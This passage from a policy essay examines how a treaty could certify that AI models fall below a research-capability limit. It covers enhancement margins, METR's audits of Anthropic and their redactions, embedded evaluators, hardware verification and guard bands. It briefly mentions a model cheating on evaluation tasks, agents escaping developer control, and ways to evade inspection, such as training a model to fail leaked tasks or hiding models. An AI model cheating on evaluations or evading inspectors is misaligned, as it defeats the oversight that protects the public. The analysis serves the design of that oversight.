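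Even so, a margin of 1.3 orders of magnitude might not be enough. If two enhancements each gave a 20-fold gain and their effects multiplied, the combined gain would be 400-fold, which would require a margin of 2.6 orders of magnitude. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the combined effect is usually much smaller, but they had too little data to check. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* likewise concludes that forecasters need new experiments, above all on how well enhancements combine.

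The margin might also be too large, because it should cover only what people add after the test. If inspectors have already given the model good tools and fine-tuning, the score already includes part of the 5- to 20-fold gain.

### Retesting the same model

The best way to find out how much remains would be to freeze a model's weights and retest it months later with the best methods then available. An early study by METR (2024) came close to this. It ran several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as fixing a broken server or looking up facts online. The raw model succeeded at 5%. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had fine-tuned, succeeded at 30% in the same basic scaffold. METR then added tools, better prompts and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

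METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model much more capable once someone has competently fine-tuned it to work as an agent. That would make certificates more reliable, but within a year OpenAI had introduced reasoning models. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that reasoning improved results on several mathematics and science tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. The extra training probably added less than 20% to the compute used. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's o1 with its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, and one version of Claude with another. For Claude, the training and the longer thinking contributed about equally to the improvement.

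If an inspectorate had certified GPT-4o, a margin of 5 would have been too small on those tests, while a margin of 20 would have been enough. However, Epoch AI's estimates for Claude ranged from 1 to 100, and it had to guess which models shared the same base. About a tenth of the tests it examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning.

More recent studies kept the weights fixed and changed only the software around them. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) ran one Qwen model through 35 successive releases of the same coding tool, on 50 programming tasks. Brilliantov and colleagues reported no statistically significant improvement with the newer releases. Fifty tasks are too few to detect a gain of a few points, but the newer releases evidently did not make the model much more capable.

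Brilliantov and colleagues similarly found that, in machine-learning contests, by far the largest gain came from letting a model run code and edit files directly instead of only writing text. Once it could do that, elaborate search strategies and teams of agents brought no significant improvement. With each of the leading models in the study, four specialised harnesses did no better than one well-prompted agent.

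*Sage-Evolve-Preview* points the other way, and it used the test that is closest to AI research. In PostTrainBench, an agent has to improve four small models by fine-tuning them, and its score is the average of their results on seven tests. The researchers first developed a harness on other tasks, changing its instructions whenever the agent repeated a mistake, such as misdiagnosing a weakness or running nearly the same experiment again. They then applied it unchanged to PostTrainBench:

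| Model running the research | Standard harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| None (the small models before fine-tuning) | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 30.3 | 37.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35.7 | 42.3 |

Claude Opus 4.8 improved the small models by 16.8 points with the standard harness and by 23.4 with the new one, about 40% more. With GLM-5.2, the new harness increased the improvement by about 60%. About half of the extra gain came from one of the seven tests, which measures how well the small models use tools, so the result may not carry over to other research work. But inspectors who tested Opus 4.8 in July, when Kirgis and colleagues reported their experiment with it, could not have used the new harness, which came out in November.

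The evidence suggests that most scaffold updates add little to a strong model's ability, but a few new methods add a great deal. Gradual gains are therefore a smaller risk to a treaty than occasional jumps whose timing nobody can predict.

### Served models and published weights

Many developers keep the weights on their own computers and let customers send requests over the internet. If a better harness appears, inspectors can retest such a model, and the developer can limit how customers use it or switch it off. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers who monitor requests and answers for dangerous uses could use a smaller safety margin, because they could intervene in time.

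A developer sees only part of what its customers do, though. Customers run their scaffolds outside the developer's systems, and a research project divided among many accounts may look like ordinary programming. A thief who copies the weights also escapes these controls, so a developer's ability to recall a served model depends on how well it secures the weights.

If a model's weights are published, nobody has to steal them, and anyone with suitable hardware can apply each new enhancement for years to come. Inspectors can download the model and test it again, but a bad result would have little effect because nobody can find and delete every copy. The state can still prohibit people from running the model, but to enforce the ban it would have to monitor a very large number of computers.

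Open models also limit what a state gains by withdrawing a served one. Outsiders can run GLM-5.2 on their own machines, as Brilliantov and colleagues did. With the standard harness, it scored 5.4 points below Claude Opus 4.8 on PostTrainBench, but the new harness raised its score by 6.9 points. If inspectors had withdrawn Opus 4.8 because of its original score, people could have got a slightly higher score from GLM-5.2 a little later.

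The value of withdrawing a model depends on how soon an equally capable open model appears. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If that company published its weights, withdrawing an American model two months after its release would keep the ability out of public use for about four months. If certificates lasted a year, the open equivalent would be available before the first renewal. This is a reason to apply the same limit to every developer before publication, since withdrawing one company's model achieves little while others can publish theirs.

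### Testing for enhancements in advance

Before certifying a model, inspectors can anticipate some enhancements by fine-tuning a copy of it, giving the copy the best available tools and raising its token budget. The computing would cost little compared with the original training, but skilled people would have to prepare the fine-tuning examples, and inspectors can only try methods they know.

To allow for methods that don't exist yet, a treaty could count a task as passed even if the model usually fails it. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy, as Davidson and colleagues describe it, required only a 10% success rate. On the time-horizon curve used earlier, with β at 0.6, a model that succeeds at 10% of 40-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of only about three hours. Under a 40-hour limit, this rule would therefore leave room for a model's 50% horizon to grow about 13-fold. It would also prohibit many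 models that nobody ever manages to improve that much.

### Certificates that expire

An expiry date requires inspectors to re-examine a model even if nobody reports a change. The right interval depends on the size of the margin and on how fast enhancements accumulate. If enhancements multiply a model's equivalent compute by *g* each year, a margin of a factor of *M* lasts log *M* / log *g* years.

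Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year for all software progress in training, with a plausible range of 2 to 50. A fivefold margin would last about eight months at 10 times a year, and from five months to more than two years across the range. These periods are probably too short, because the estimate includes improvements that only help people train new models. A separate figure for enhancements to finished models would be more useful, but Epoch AI notes that developers publish too little about their post-training compute to establish a trend.

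Renewals would also be a burden. At the $360,000 per test calculated earlier for a 40-hour limit, testing 40 models twice a year would cost about $29 million a year. The inspectorate would need new secret tasks for each round because old ones leak. If it fell behind, hospitals and companies could lose access to a harmless model only because its certificate had expired. The parties could keep a certificate valid during a late review, but a developer might then have an incentive to cause delays.

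### Retesting after a change

The parties could instead require a new test whenever something important changes. Stelling and colleagues grade companies on whether they schedule evaluations according to growth in effective compute, which combines the compute used with gains in efficiency. One policy they reviewed scored 0% on this because it did not mention how often the company would test. It scored 25% on allowing for later enhancements because it acknowledged the uncertainty but did not specify the size of the allowance.

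A treaty clause would need a list of changes that an inspector could check, such as:

- fine-tuning that uses more than a set number of FLOP
- new tools, for example permission to start training runs
- a higher limit on tokens per task
- more copies working on the same project.

Each item can be set too low or too high. If every update to a scaffold required a full test, testing the 35 releases of that coding tool would have cost $12.6 million and revealed little. A FLOP limit high enough to exempt ordinary customers would miss the kinds of fine-tuning that use the least compute.

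The list also leaves out discoveries made outside the developer's organisation. To account for these, the inspectorate could keep a few reference models with frozen weights and try each promising new method on them. If a method raised their scores by more than the agreed margin, the inspectors would reopen the certificates of all similar models. This seems the best defence against sudden gains in ability, though it can't detect a method that a company keeps secret.

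### Certifying the whole system

Inspectors could also certify the model together with its scaffold, tools, token budget and number of copies, and prohibit running the weights in any other setup. They would then need a much smaller margin for later enhancements, because the developer could not legally add any without a new certificate.

The difficulty is making sure that the certified system is the one people run. Scher and Thiergart suggest secure areas on chips that run only code approved by both sides, so that inspectors could confirm that the weights and code in use are the ones that were tested. To monitor every copy, they would use strong security to keep the weights inside a closely watched data centre. They warn that existing chips may not withstand a determined government.

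They also propose restricting the connections between groups of chips, for example groups of 128, so that each group can answer requests but can't join a large training run. That would hinder the training of a new model, but 128 chips are more than enough to fine-tune an existing one, so inspectors would still have to check what each group is doing.

Certifying whole systems would suit a few large developers, whose internal research systems are the main concern. It would be unworkable for every business that builds a tool on top of a model, and it can't apply to published weights, because the people who download them choose their own setup.

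For published weights, the remaining option is to test before release and leave a large margin for ability gained later. A treaty could therefore set a lower capability limit for publishing a model than for serving it, and require developers to serve a model for a year or more before publishing it. Inspectors could use that time to see what abilities customers and researchers add. The delay would disadvantage independent researchers and smaller countries, since they rely most on open models and would depend on the large developers for longer.

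## Who would certify that a model falls below the threshold

Certifying a model requires writing the tests, running them, and deciding whether the results put the model above the legal limit. One organisation could do all three, but each job calls for different strengths. Test writers need research skill and the ability to keep the tests secret. The people who run the tests need access to the model and a lot of computing power. Whoever makes the legal finding needs authority that rival governments accept.

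Separating testing from the legal finding also makes it harder for a government to influence the verdict. METR got three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same recorded runs, depending on how it counted cheating. If the testers also made the legal finding, a government could pressure them to choose the number that gave the verdict it wanted, and outsiders might never notice. The government would have to argue its case publicly if the testers had to report all three numbers and another body applied a published rule.

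Nuclear inspections already separate these jobs. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors report what they find, and a board of member states decides whether a country has broken its obligations. That decision can be slow. In November 2003 the agency reported that Iran had failed for years to declare nuclear material and activities, but the board did not formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005. If time horizons double every four months, they grow about 45-fold in those 22 months. An AI treaty could separate the jobs in the same way, but it would need to reach decisions faster.

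### When the developer does all three jobs

Under their own safety policies, AI companies write most of the tests, run them and decide what the results mean. They understand their models better than anyone else and have complete access to them, but they also have the most to lose from a high score. METR's reviews of two Anthropic risk reports show how self-assessment can go wrong even at a company that invites criticism.

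The first report, from February 2026, argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. In its May review, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence Anthropic presented. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field.

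Anthropic then prepared changes to the report, and METR wrote a second review to cover them, which still directs readers to the first. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, such as internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Anthropic may well have been correct about its model, but a foreign government reading the report would have had no good way to tell.

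METR thought the public version of the second report, from August, understated the acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what the private version added. Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its private estimate, but it made a result too close to call look like a clear pass.

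These findings exist only because Anthropic showed METR the private version and let it publish its objections. A company that never invites a reviewer has no such findings against it, so the two cases don't show that Anthropic is a worse judge of its own models than its competitors are of theirs. They are still reason enough for a treaty body not to accept a developer's summary in place of the evidence behind it.

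### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's investigation of acceleration at Anthropic is the closest anyone has come to the kind of inspection a treaty would need. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's list of what it could see. The list includes test scores, staffing figures, historical data on the efficiency of Anthropic's training methods, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. Two Anthropic researchers, who METR believes know the most at the company about measuring acceleration, met often with METR's team and collected data for it.

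Anthropic, however, withheld a few pieces of information that it considered too sensitive, and the roughly 15 interviews excluded some topics. METR also worked only from records and conversations. As Brinsa explains, it neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it could not test them itself. METR audited the company's evidence, but a treaty inspectorate would also have to test the models.

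Audits of this kind need few staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time staff. Over 11 weeks, that is about 1,100 hours. An inspectorate that audited ten developers twice a year at the same depth would need 22,000 hours, or about a dozen full-time auditors. It would be harder to find a dozen people with the right skills who don't already work for an AI company.

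Publication was the main difficulty. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and say whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. It could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a post on X, reproduced by ETV Bharat, METR said that the public must therefore rely on its judgement "more than we consider ideal".

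A second opinion would be especially valuable here because much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Another team with the same documents might have reached a different figure, and outsiders can't tell how different it would have been.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, gave two reasons for the redactions. The details were commercially sensitive, and publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He thinks the company made the right decision, but says it is still weighing the pros and cons.

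His second reason is a good argument against publishing the evidence, but not against showing it to inspectors bound to secrecy. Under a treaty, however, some of those inspectors would come from rival countries. The facts that would best convince China that an American company was below the limit might also help Chinese companies catch up, and vice versa.

Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle to certifying AI research ability than to certifying some other risks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the danger that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating outside their developers' control. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, none of the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions. A company can describe how it monitors its agents without revealing how it trains its models, but explaining how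 AI speeds up its research would reveal a good deal about that research.

One remedy would be to let a few more people read the full report. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. Treaty parties could appoint a small panel of experts to read the unredacted report at a secure site and publish only whether they agreed with it. The public would still have to trust these additional readers, but would no longer depend on a single team picked by the company.

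### Who picks the evaluator

METR relies on donations and takes no payment for assessing risk, although companies give it access and free tokens. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a similar standard. Evaluators should know how tests of advanced models can go wrong. They should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

The last condition is hard for any invited evaluator to meet, because the company can end its access. A company that disliked one review could choose a more lenient reviewer for the next. METR's experience is mildly reassuring, since METR criticised Anthropic in May and had wider access by August. But Anthropic had a reputation for safety to protect, and METR had found no reason to stop a model. Nobody knows whether a company would invite back an evaluator whose finding had caused it to lose a year's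 work.

Evaluators are also a small community. METR partners with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the largest AI models. These ties spread scarce knowledge, but they also mean that organisations that look separate may share the same methods and miss the same things.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

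On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge. Anthropic began with METR a month later. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the network).

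Anthropic can't veto METR's findings under this arrangement, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge publicly without revealing what they cover. These terms are much better than those of the earlier 11-week investigation, which McCandlish describes as separate. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the permitted grounds for redaction as customer data, legal privilege and model architecture. If Anthropic keeps to that list, it should have to leave in much of what it removed in November, such as evidence about research bottlenecks. METR's first report as an embedded evaluator will show whether Anthropic keeps to the list.

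Anthropic has three tiers of access for evaluators, and only METR is in the top one. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. NDTV, citing Reuters, also reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, though Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

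Anthropic compares the arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks, but the two are alike only in their access. Bank examiners work for an authority that can demand documents, impose penalties and restrict what a bank does, and the bank can't ask them to leave. METR's staff are there by invitation and can publish a finding but can't enforce it.

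OpenAI's version is weaker. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI instead presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord.

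Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed that accord in September. It is voluntary and includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company that hired a friendly auditor for a narrow review could reasonably claim to have kept the pledge, so a foreign government would learn little from a company's signature.

### Powers that come from law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The AI Office can evaluate such a model when the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is following the rules, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can then order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover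 or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

This is the nearest existing equivalent to a certifying authority, since the same institution can test a model and impose legal consequences based on the result. But the Act contains no threshold for AI research ability, and it mainly covers models that developers place on the European market. A model that an American company uses only for its own research could fall largely outside the Act, even though such a model would be the first concern of a treaty on AI research ability.

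US state measures such as Illinois's SB 315 and California's registry of auditors could help build a profession of AI auditors from which a treaty body could later recruit. They can't settle anything between countries, because the US Constitution forbids states to make treaties. A Chinese official would have no reason to rely on an Illinois auditor's findings unless the federal government adopted them as its own.

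### Governments as testers

Several governments have AI security institutes. Their staff can handle classified information, and a law could give them access that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. The institutes are independent of the developers but not of their own governments. In September 2025, the US institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. Even if every test was sound, China would be very unlikely to accept that institute's certification of models under a treaty.

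An international network of these institutes has existed since November 2024 and has run joint tests, so it has some practice in agreeing on methods. China was not among its ten founding members. A new international body, like the one the Finnish and Norwegian leaders asked UN members to explore, could include both powers from the start, but it would begin without tests, a laboratory or a record of good judgement.

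| Candidate | Skill | Access | Independence | Acceptance by rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows its own models best | Complete | None | Very low |
| A non-profit such as METR | High, with few staff | Whatever the company grants | Takes no payment, but the company chooses it | Low abroad, though its methods could earn respect |
| A national institute | Varies by country | Can rest on law | Free of the company but not of its own government | Low |
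| The network of institutes | Pools its members' experience | None of its own | Depends on the members | Moderate among members, low in China |
| A new international body | None at first | Whatever the treaty grants | Depends on who sits on its board | Potentially the highest |

No candidate is strong on every criterion, which is another reason to divide the work. Developers would hand over the scaffolds and settings that work best. Specialists from non-profits and institutes in several countries would write the tests. Teams including inspectors from the developer's country and a rival country would run them, and a council of the treaty parties would make the legal finding.

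Mixed teams need a rule for when their inspectors disagree. MIRI's draft treaty requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve a monitored training run, and the parties could require the same for certificates. If each side has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a model that is above the limit, and their errors are independent, both will clear it only 4% of the time. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a model that is below the limit, at least one will refuse it 19% of the time. Requiring both approvals therefore prevents many wrong clearances but causes more wrong refusals. It also lets either country block a competitor's model without good cause, so the parties would need a quick appeal to experts from third countries.

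### Secret tests and secret weights

During an inspection, the inspectors don't want the developer to see the test tasks, and the developer doesn't want anyone to copy the model's weights.

Leaked tasks usually inflate a model's score, because the answers were in its training data. Under a prohibition, a developer could instead use leaked tasks to train its model to fail those specific tasks. The model would keep the rest of its research ability and still be certified. Governments that contribute tasks to the official test would have a motive to pass them to their own companies.

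Inspectors could look for this by having each party write half of the tasks. If a Chinese model solved 21 of the 30 American tasks but only 6 of the 30 Chinese ones, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The Chinese tasks might be harder, so inspectors would compare the result with other models' scores on the same two halves.

To stop a party from changing its tasks after seeing a rival's model, the inspectorate could collect a hash of each task beforehand. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single letter gives a different one, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the file. After the tests, the inspectorate would recompute the hashes and check whether they match. The method is decades old and costs almost nothing.

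Weights are harder to protect. Trusted execution environments, the sealed chip areas that Scher and Thiergart propose for confirming which model is running, could also keep the weights secret. The inspectors would send encrypted tasks, the developer would load encrypted weights, and the chip would decrypt both inside the sealed area and release only the agreed result. Nvidia already sells AI chips with such a feature. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of the whole procedure to be available soon, though not necessarily versions that could withstand attacks by a government.

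Releasing only a score can also hide cheating. METR had to examine what GPT-5.6 Sol had done to find out how often it cheated, which the score alone would not have shown. Inspectors therefore need to read the test records, but these reveal the tasks to the developer's side and the model's methods to the rival side. Inspectors also need to fine-tune a copy of the model to check for hidden ability, so the sealed area has to be large enough for training as well as testing.

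The low-tech alternative is a data centre that both sides helped to build and guard, with no connection to the outside. The developer would bring the weights on a drive, mixed teams would test them and read the records on site, and both sides would then watch the drive being destroyed. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing facilities "a tall order" and say governments would need to start on them early. They also mention a more distant possibility, in which an AI system that both sides trust runs the tests and reports only the verdict. That would keep human inspectors away from the secrets, but both sides would first have to certify the AI inspector.

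### Showing that the tested model is the one in use

A developer could submit a weak model for testing and use a stronger one in its own research, and inspectors could not rely on model names to detect the switch. The Indian Express notes that METR knew Anthropic's unreleased models as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and understood that the company used different codenames internally. Using separate names was a sensible precaution in a friendly investigation, but in a treaty inspection, the inspectors would have to take the developer's word for which model was which.

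Hashes would show whether a model running on monitored chips is the one inspectors tested. During the test, the chip computes a hash of the weights and the inspectorate records it. Whenever a data centre later loads a model, a secure part of the chip computes the hash again and reports it. If the two hashes match, the weights are identical, but the scaffold needs its own hash.

Even harmless fine-tuning changes the hash of a model's weights, so inspectors would need a way to approve minor updates quickly. The hash check also can't detect weights that a developer runs on a chip the inspectors have never seen.

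A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, does more than compare hashes. It places a secure processor next to the AI chip, inside a case that can destroy the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the work the operator has declared. It can also control which other chips the AI chip may connect to. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Governments would still have to fit it to a very large number of chips and agree on who manufactures the processor.

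### Models that nobody declares

An inspectorate can only certify the models it knows about. Anthropic's August report disclosed Model 2, which the company has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The public learned of the model on 14 August, a few weeks after its training had finished. Models 3 and 4, which finished training between August and October, appear in METR's November assessment. These delays are short by the standards of ordinary regulation, but they could be too long for a ban on models that can do AI research, because a company can start using such a model to develop its successor the day it is ready.

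METR dated unreleased models by when they became available to most employees, so that it could place them on the same timeline as public ones. A treaty would have to require a declaration earlier, when training starts. The same August report shows why inspectors should not wait for companies to disclose problems. For 11 months, until April, filters meant to stop the models from helping to build biological weapons had not been running on certain conversations with contractors, and Anthropic made this public four months later.

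Inspectors looking for a model that a government is hiding would start with the chips. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make advanced AI chips and developers can spread a training run over many small sites. Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. They would need permission to enter but no new technology.

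Chips could also report roughly where they are. A server at a known location sends a chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within one millisecond is at most 150 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down its location. But if someone extracts the key, another device can answer in the chip's place, so chips would need much better protection against tampering.

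Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check how they have been used. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its operator keeps a register of every job, and inspectors rerun parts of randomly chosen jobs to see whether they get the same output. If 1% of the entries are false, checking 300 entries this way gives a 95% chance of catching at least one false entry. The operator then has to show that the unverified hours are too few for a prohibited training run.

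How many chip-hours inspectors can leave unverified depends on the rule. If inspectors in this example verify all but 200,000 chip-hours, less than 3% of the total, the unverified hours could still supply about 3 × 10²³ FLOP at the chip speeds used earlier. That is well below the 10²⁴ FLOP at which MIRI's draft prohibits a training run, but three times its limit for further training of an existing model. This kind of accounting can therefore rule out a large secret training run, but it is much less useful against someone who secretly improves a certified model.

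Insiders may be the best source of information on hidden models. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and both have strong precedents in other fields. An engineer who has worked with an undeclared model can tell inspectors that it exists and where it runs, which they could not learn by counting chips. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, and a treaty could make them compulsory. But employees in some countries would take a great personal risk by speaking, and a government that closely controls its AI companies can choose whom inspectors meet.

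| Mechanism | What it would establish | Readiness, as Scher and Thiergart saw it in late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Site visits, chip counts and cameras | Declared chips stay where they are | Possible at once, if governments allow entry |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Hidden models or false declarations | Strong precedents, no new hardware |
| Trusted execution environments | The agreed test ran on the agreed weights | Simple versions soon, perhaps not secure against a state |
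| Location checks on chips | Where each chip is | Needs new chips or an added processor, and better protection |
| Rerunning declared work | The register of jobs is honest | Needs a data centre that all sides trust |
| FlexHEG processors | Chips do only the declared work | Less than two years to design and test one version |

Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the mechanisms they examined needed years of research before anyone could use them. They are still hopeful because physical access can often make up for missing technology. A treaty that began before the hardware was ready would therefore need foreign inspectors inside the data centres of the leading American and Chinese companies. So far, Anthropic has given desks to six people from a Californian non-profit but has not shown them the model architecture.

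## How a treaty clause could be written for an uncertain measurement

Even an inspectorate that both sides trusted, with full access to the models, would get only an estimate with a range of uncertainty, and would have to decide from that whether to grant a certificate. Police have the same problem when they measure speed with radar, as do food inspectors when they test for traces of banned drugs, and both have rules for results close to the legal limit.

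### Guard bands

*Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), sets out the general method. OIML is the intergovernmental body for measurements with legal effects, and its text reproduces JCGM 106, the joint guidance of the main international measurement and standards bodies. The tolerance limit is the highest true value the law permits, and the acceptance limit is the highest measured value inspectors will accept. The guard band is the interval between the two limits.

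Without a guard band, the two limits are the same. An item that measures at the limit then has about a 50% chance of being above it, if errors in either direction are equally likely. Inspectors can protect the public by accepting only items that measure well below the limit, which OIML calls guarded acceptance. A common choice is a guard band of twice the standard uncertainty, which limits the chance of accepting a bad item to at most 2.3% if the errors follow a bell curve.

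Inspectors can instead use guarded rejection, acting only on results well above the limit to protect the person they are checking. Suppose a radar has a standard uncertainty of 2% and the speed limit is 100 km/h. Police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue a ticket only when the radar reads 107 km/h or more. OIML treats the choice of acceptance limit as a policy decision because it depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

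### A 40-hour limit with a guard band

Suppose again that a treaty prohibits models with a 50% time horizon above 40 hours. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an upper bound of 55 hours, which is about 3.4 times the estimate. If inspectors apply the same error factor to every model, the highest measured horizon they can accept is

pass mark = 40 / (55 / 16) ≈ 11.6 hours

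Claude Opus 4.6, which METR measured at about 12 hours, would just fail.

This calculation applies one model's error to another. The interval for Opus 4.6 itself reached 66 hours, 5.5 times its estimate, and using that factor would lower its pass mark to 7.3 hours. The factor for Mythos Preview is also uncertain, because 16 hours was a minimum, at the edge of what METR's tasks could measure. A treaty body would need a separate error estimate for each model, from a test with enough long tasks.

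The borrowed factor is still good enough to show what a guard band costs. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and 3.4 marks the top of a 95% interval, inspectors would clear models at these rates:

| True time horizon | Chance of clearance with a 40-hour pass mark | Chance of clearance with an 11.6-hour pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | Over 99% | 91% |
| 10 hours | 99% | 60% |
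| 20 hours | 86% | 20% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 2.5% |
| 60 hours | 26% | 0.5% |

The guard band nearly eliminates false clearances, but inspectors would refuse four out of five models with a true horizon of 20 hours, which is half the limit. Developers would lose legal models, and customers would lose the benefits of using them. Horizons double roughly every four months, so a factor of 3.4 would in effect bring the limit forward by about seven months.

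The parties could choose a narrower guard band. On the same assumptions, and if inspectors know nothing else about the model, accepting up to a 10% chance that the model is above the limit would put the pass mark at about 18 hours. Opus 4.6 would then get its certificate. Accepting only a 1% chance would put the pass mark at about 9 hours.

Better tests would be a less burdensome remedy. Using roughly four times as many independent tasks would halve the error on the logarithmic scale and raise the pass mark from 11.6 to about 22 hours. The inspectorate would pay for the extra tasks, but developers would keep many harmless models that the lower pass mark would prohibit.

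A guard band covers only the errors that inspectors have estimated. OIML's method assumes that they are measuring a single quantity and have already corrected for every significant bias they know about. Measurements of AI research ability meet neither condition. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, would pass at 11.3 hours or fail at 71 hours, depending on how inspectors treat its cheating. A treaty therefore has to specify the scoring rule before it sets the guard band. Any margin for abilities that people add after certification would be in addition to the guard band.

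### How a measurement dispute held up a nuclear limit

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the yield of underground nuclear weapon tests long before they agreed on how to measure it. Their Threshold Test Ban Treaty prohibits tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Nixon and Brezhnev signed it in July 1974, but it did not enter into force until December 1990. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) recount in *The Politics of Verification* that US officials had considered limits of 75 and 100 kilotons before the defense secretary insisted on at least 150.

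Each side planned to estimate the other's yields from abroad by measuring seismic waves. The magnitude of the waves rises with the logarithm of the yield, so a small error in magnitude causes a large percentage error in the estimated yield. The US formula relied heavily on tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The rock under Alaska and the Soviet test sites transmits them better. When American experts applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, it gave 300 kilotons.

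Critics of the treaty concluded that nobody could verify the limit. They argued that the method was uncertain by a factor of two, so a legal 150-kiloton test would occasionally look like a 300-kiloton one (Heritage Foundation, *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*). Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, argued that experts who ignored the differences between test sites had overestimated Soviet yields and wrongly accused the Soviet Union of cheating.

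The treaty included a way to correct the bias. Each side had to tell the other the yields of two tests in each geologically distinct area, so that both could calibrate their formulas. But this exchange depended on ratification, and doubts about the measurements were one reason the Senate had not ratified the treaty. The two governments did not exchange the data until June 1988.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) reports that by the time of ratification, American experts knew more about Soviet geology and had calibrated their seismic estimates against on-site measurements, which lowered their estimates of Soviet yields. It also describes new protocols that let each country measure the shock wave of the other's larger explosions from as close as 35 feet. The two countries tried out such measurements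 at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiments, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the success of those experiments led to ratification.

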